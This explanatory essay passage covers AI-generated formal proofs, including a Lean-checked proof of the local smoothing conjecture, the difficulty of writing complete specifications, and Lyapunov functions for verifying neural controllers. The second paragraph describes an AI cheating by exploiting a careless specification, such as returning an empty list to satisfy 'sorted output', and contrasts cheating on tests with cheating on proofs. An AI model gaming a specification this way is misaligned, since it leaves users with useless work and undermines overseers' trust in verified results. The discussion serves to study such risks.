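AI has made finding proofs much easier since Dickson wrote. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day the proof also existed in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI published both versions and discussed the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Because a small, trusted program does the checking, people can rely on such a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it.

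Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but thought modelling and specification would remain hard. Ammann also expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. Suppose someone asks an AI for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the AI can prove it. The user can fix this by also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input. Nobody knows how to complete a specification such as "do not harm anyone" in the same way. Dalrymple has said that it is much harder for AI systems to cheat on proofs than on tests, because a proof has to cover every case. That is true when the specification is right, but an AI can also cheat by exploiting a careless specification.

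Better provers will also help with neural networks, but only where a manageable proof exists. An AI could try far more explanations of a network than Gross and colleagues did. But if there is no short reason why the network's errors cancel out, the shortest proof may be hardly better than running the model on all 10^5000 inputs.

A single property can have a short proof even if the whole network has no short description. For example, engineers can sometimes prove that a controller is stable by using a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of the system a number, like a height. If every step lowers the height, a system that starts inside a bowl can never climb over its rim. The engineers therefore only have to check one step from every state, instead of every possible future. These functions are hard to find but much easier to check, so the goal of Ammann's programme is to have AI learn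 them for systems with neural controllers. This could work for a drone or a power grid, where engineers know which states are dangerous. For an AI that writes emails and does research, nobody yet knows what the function should measure.
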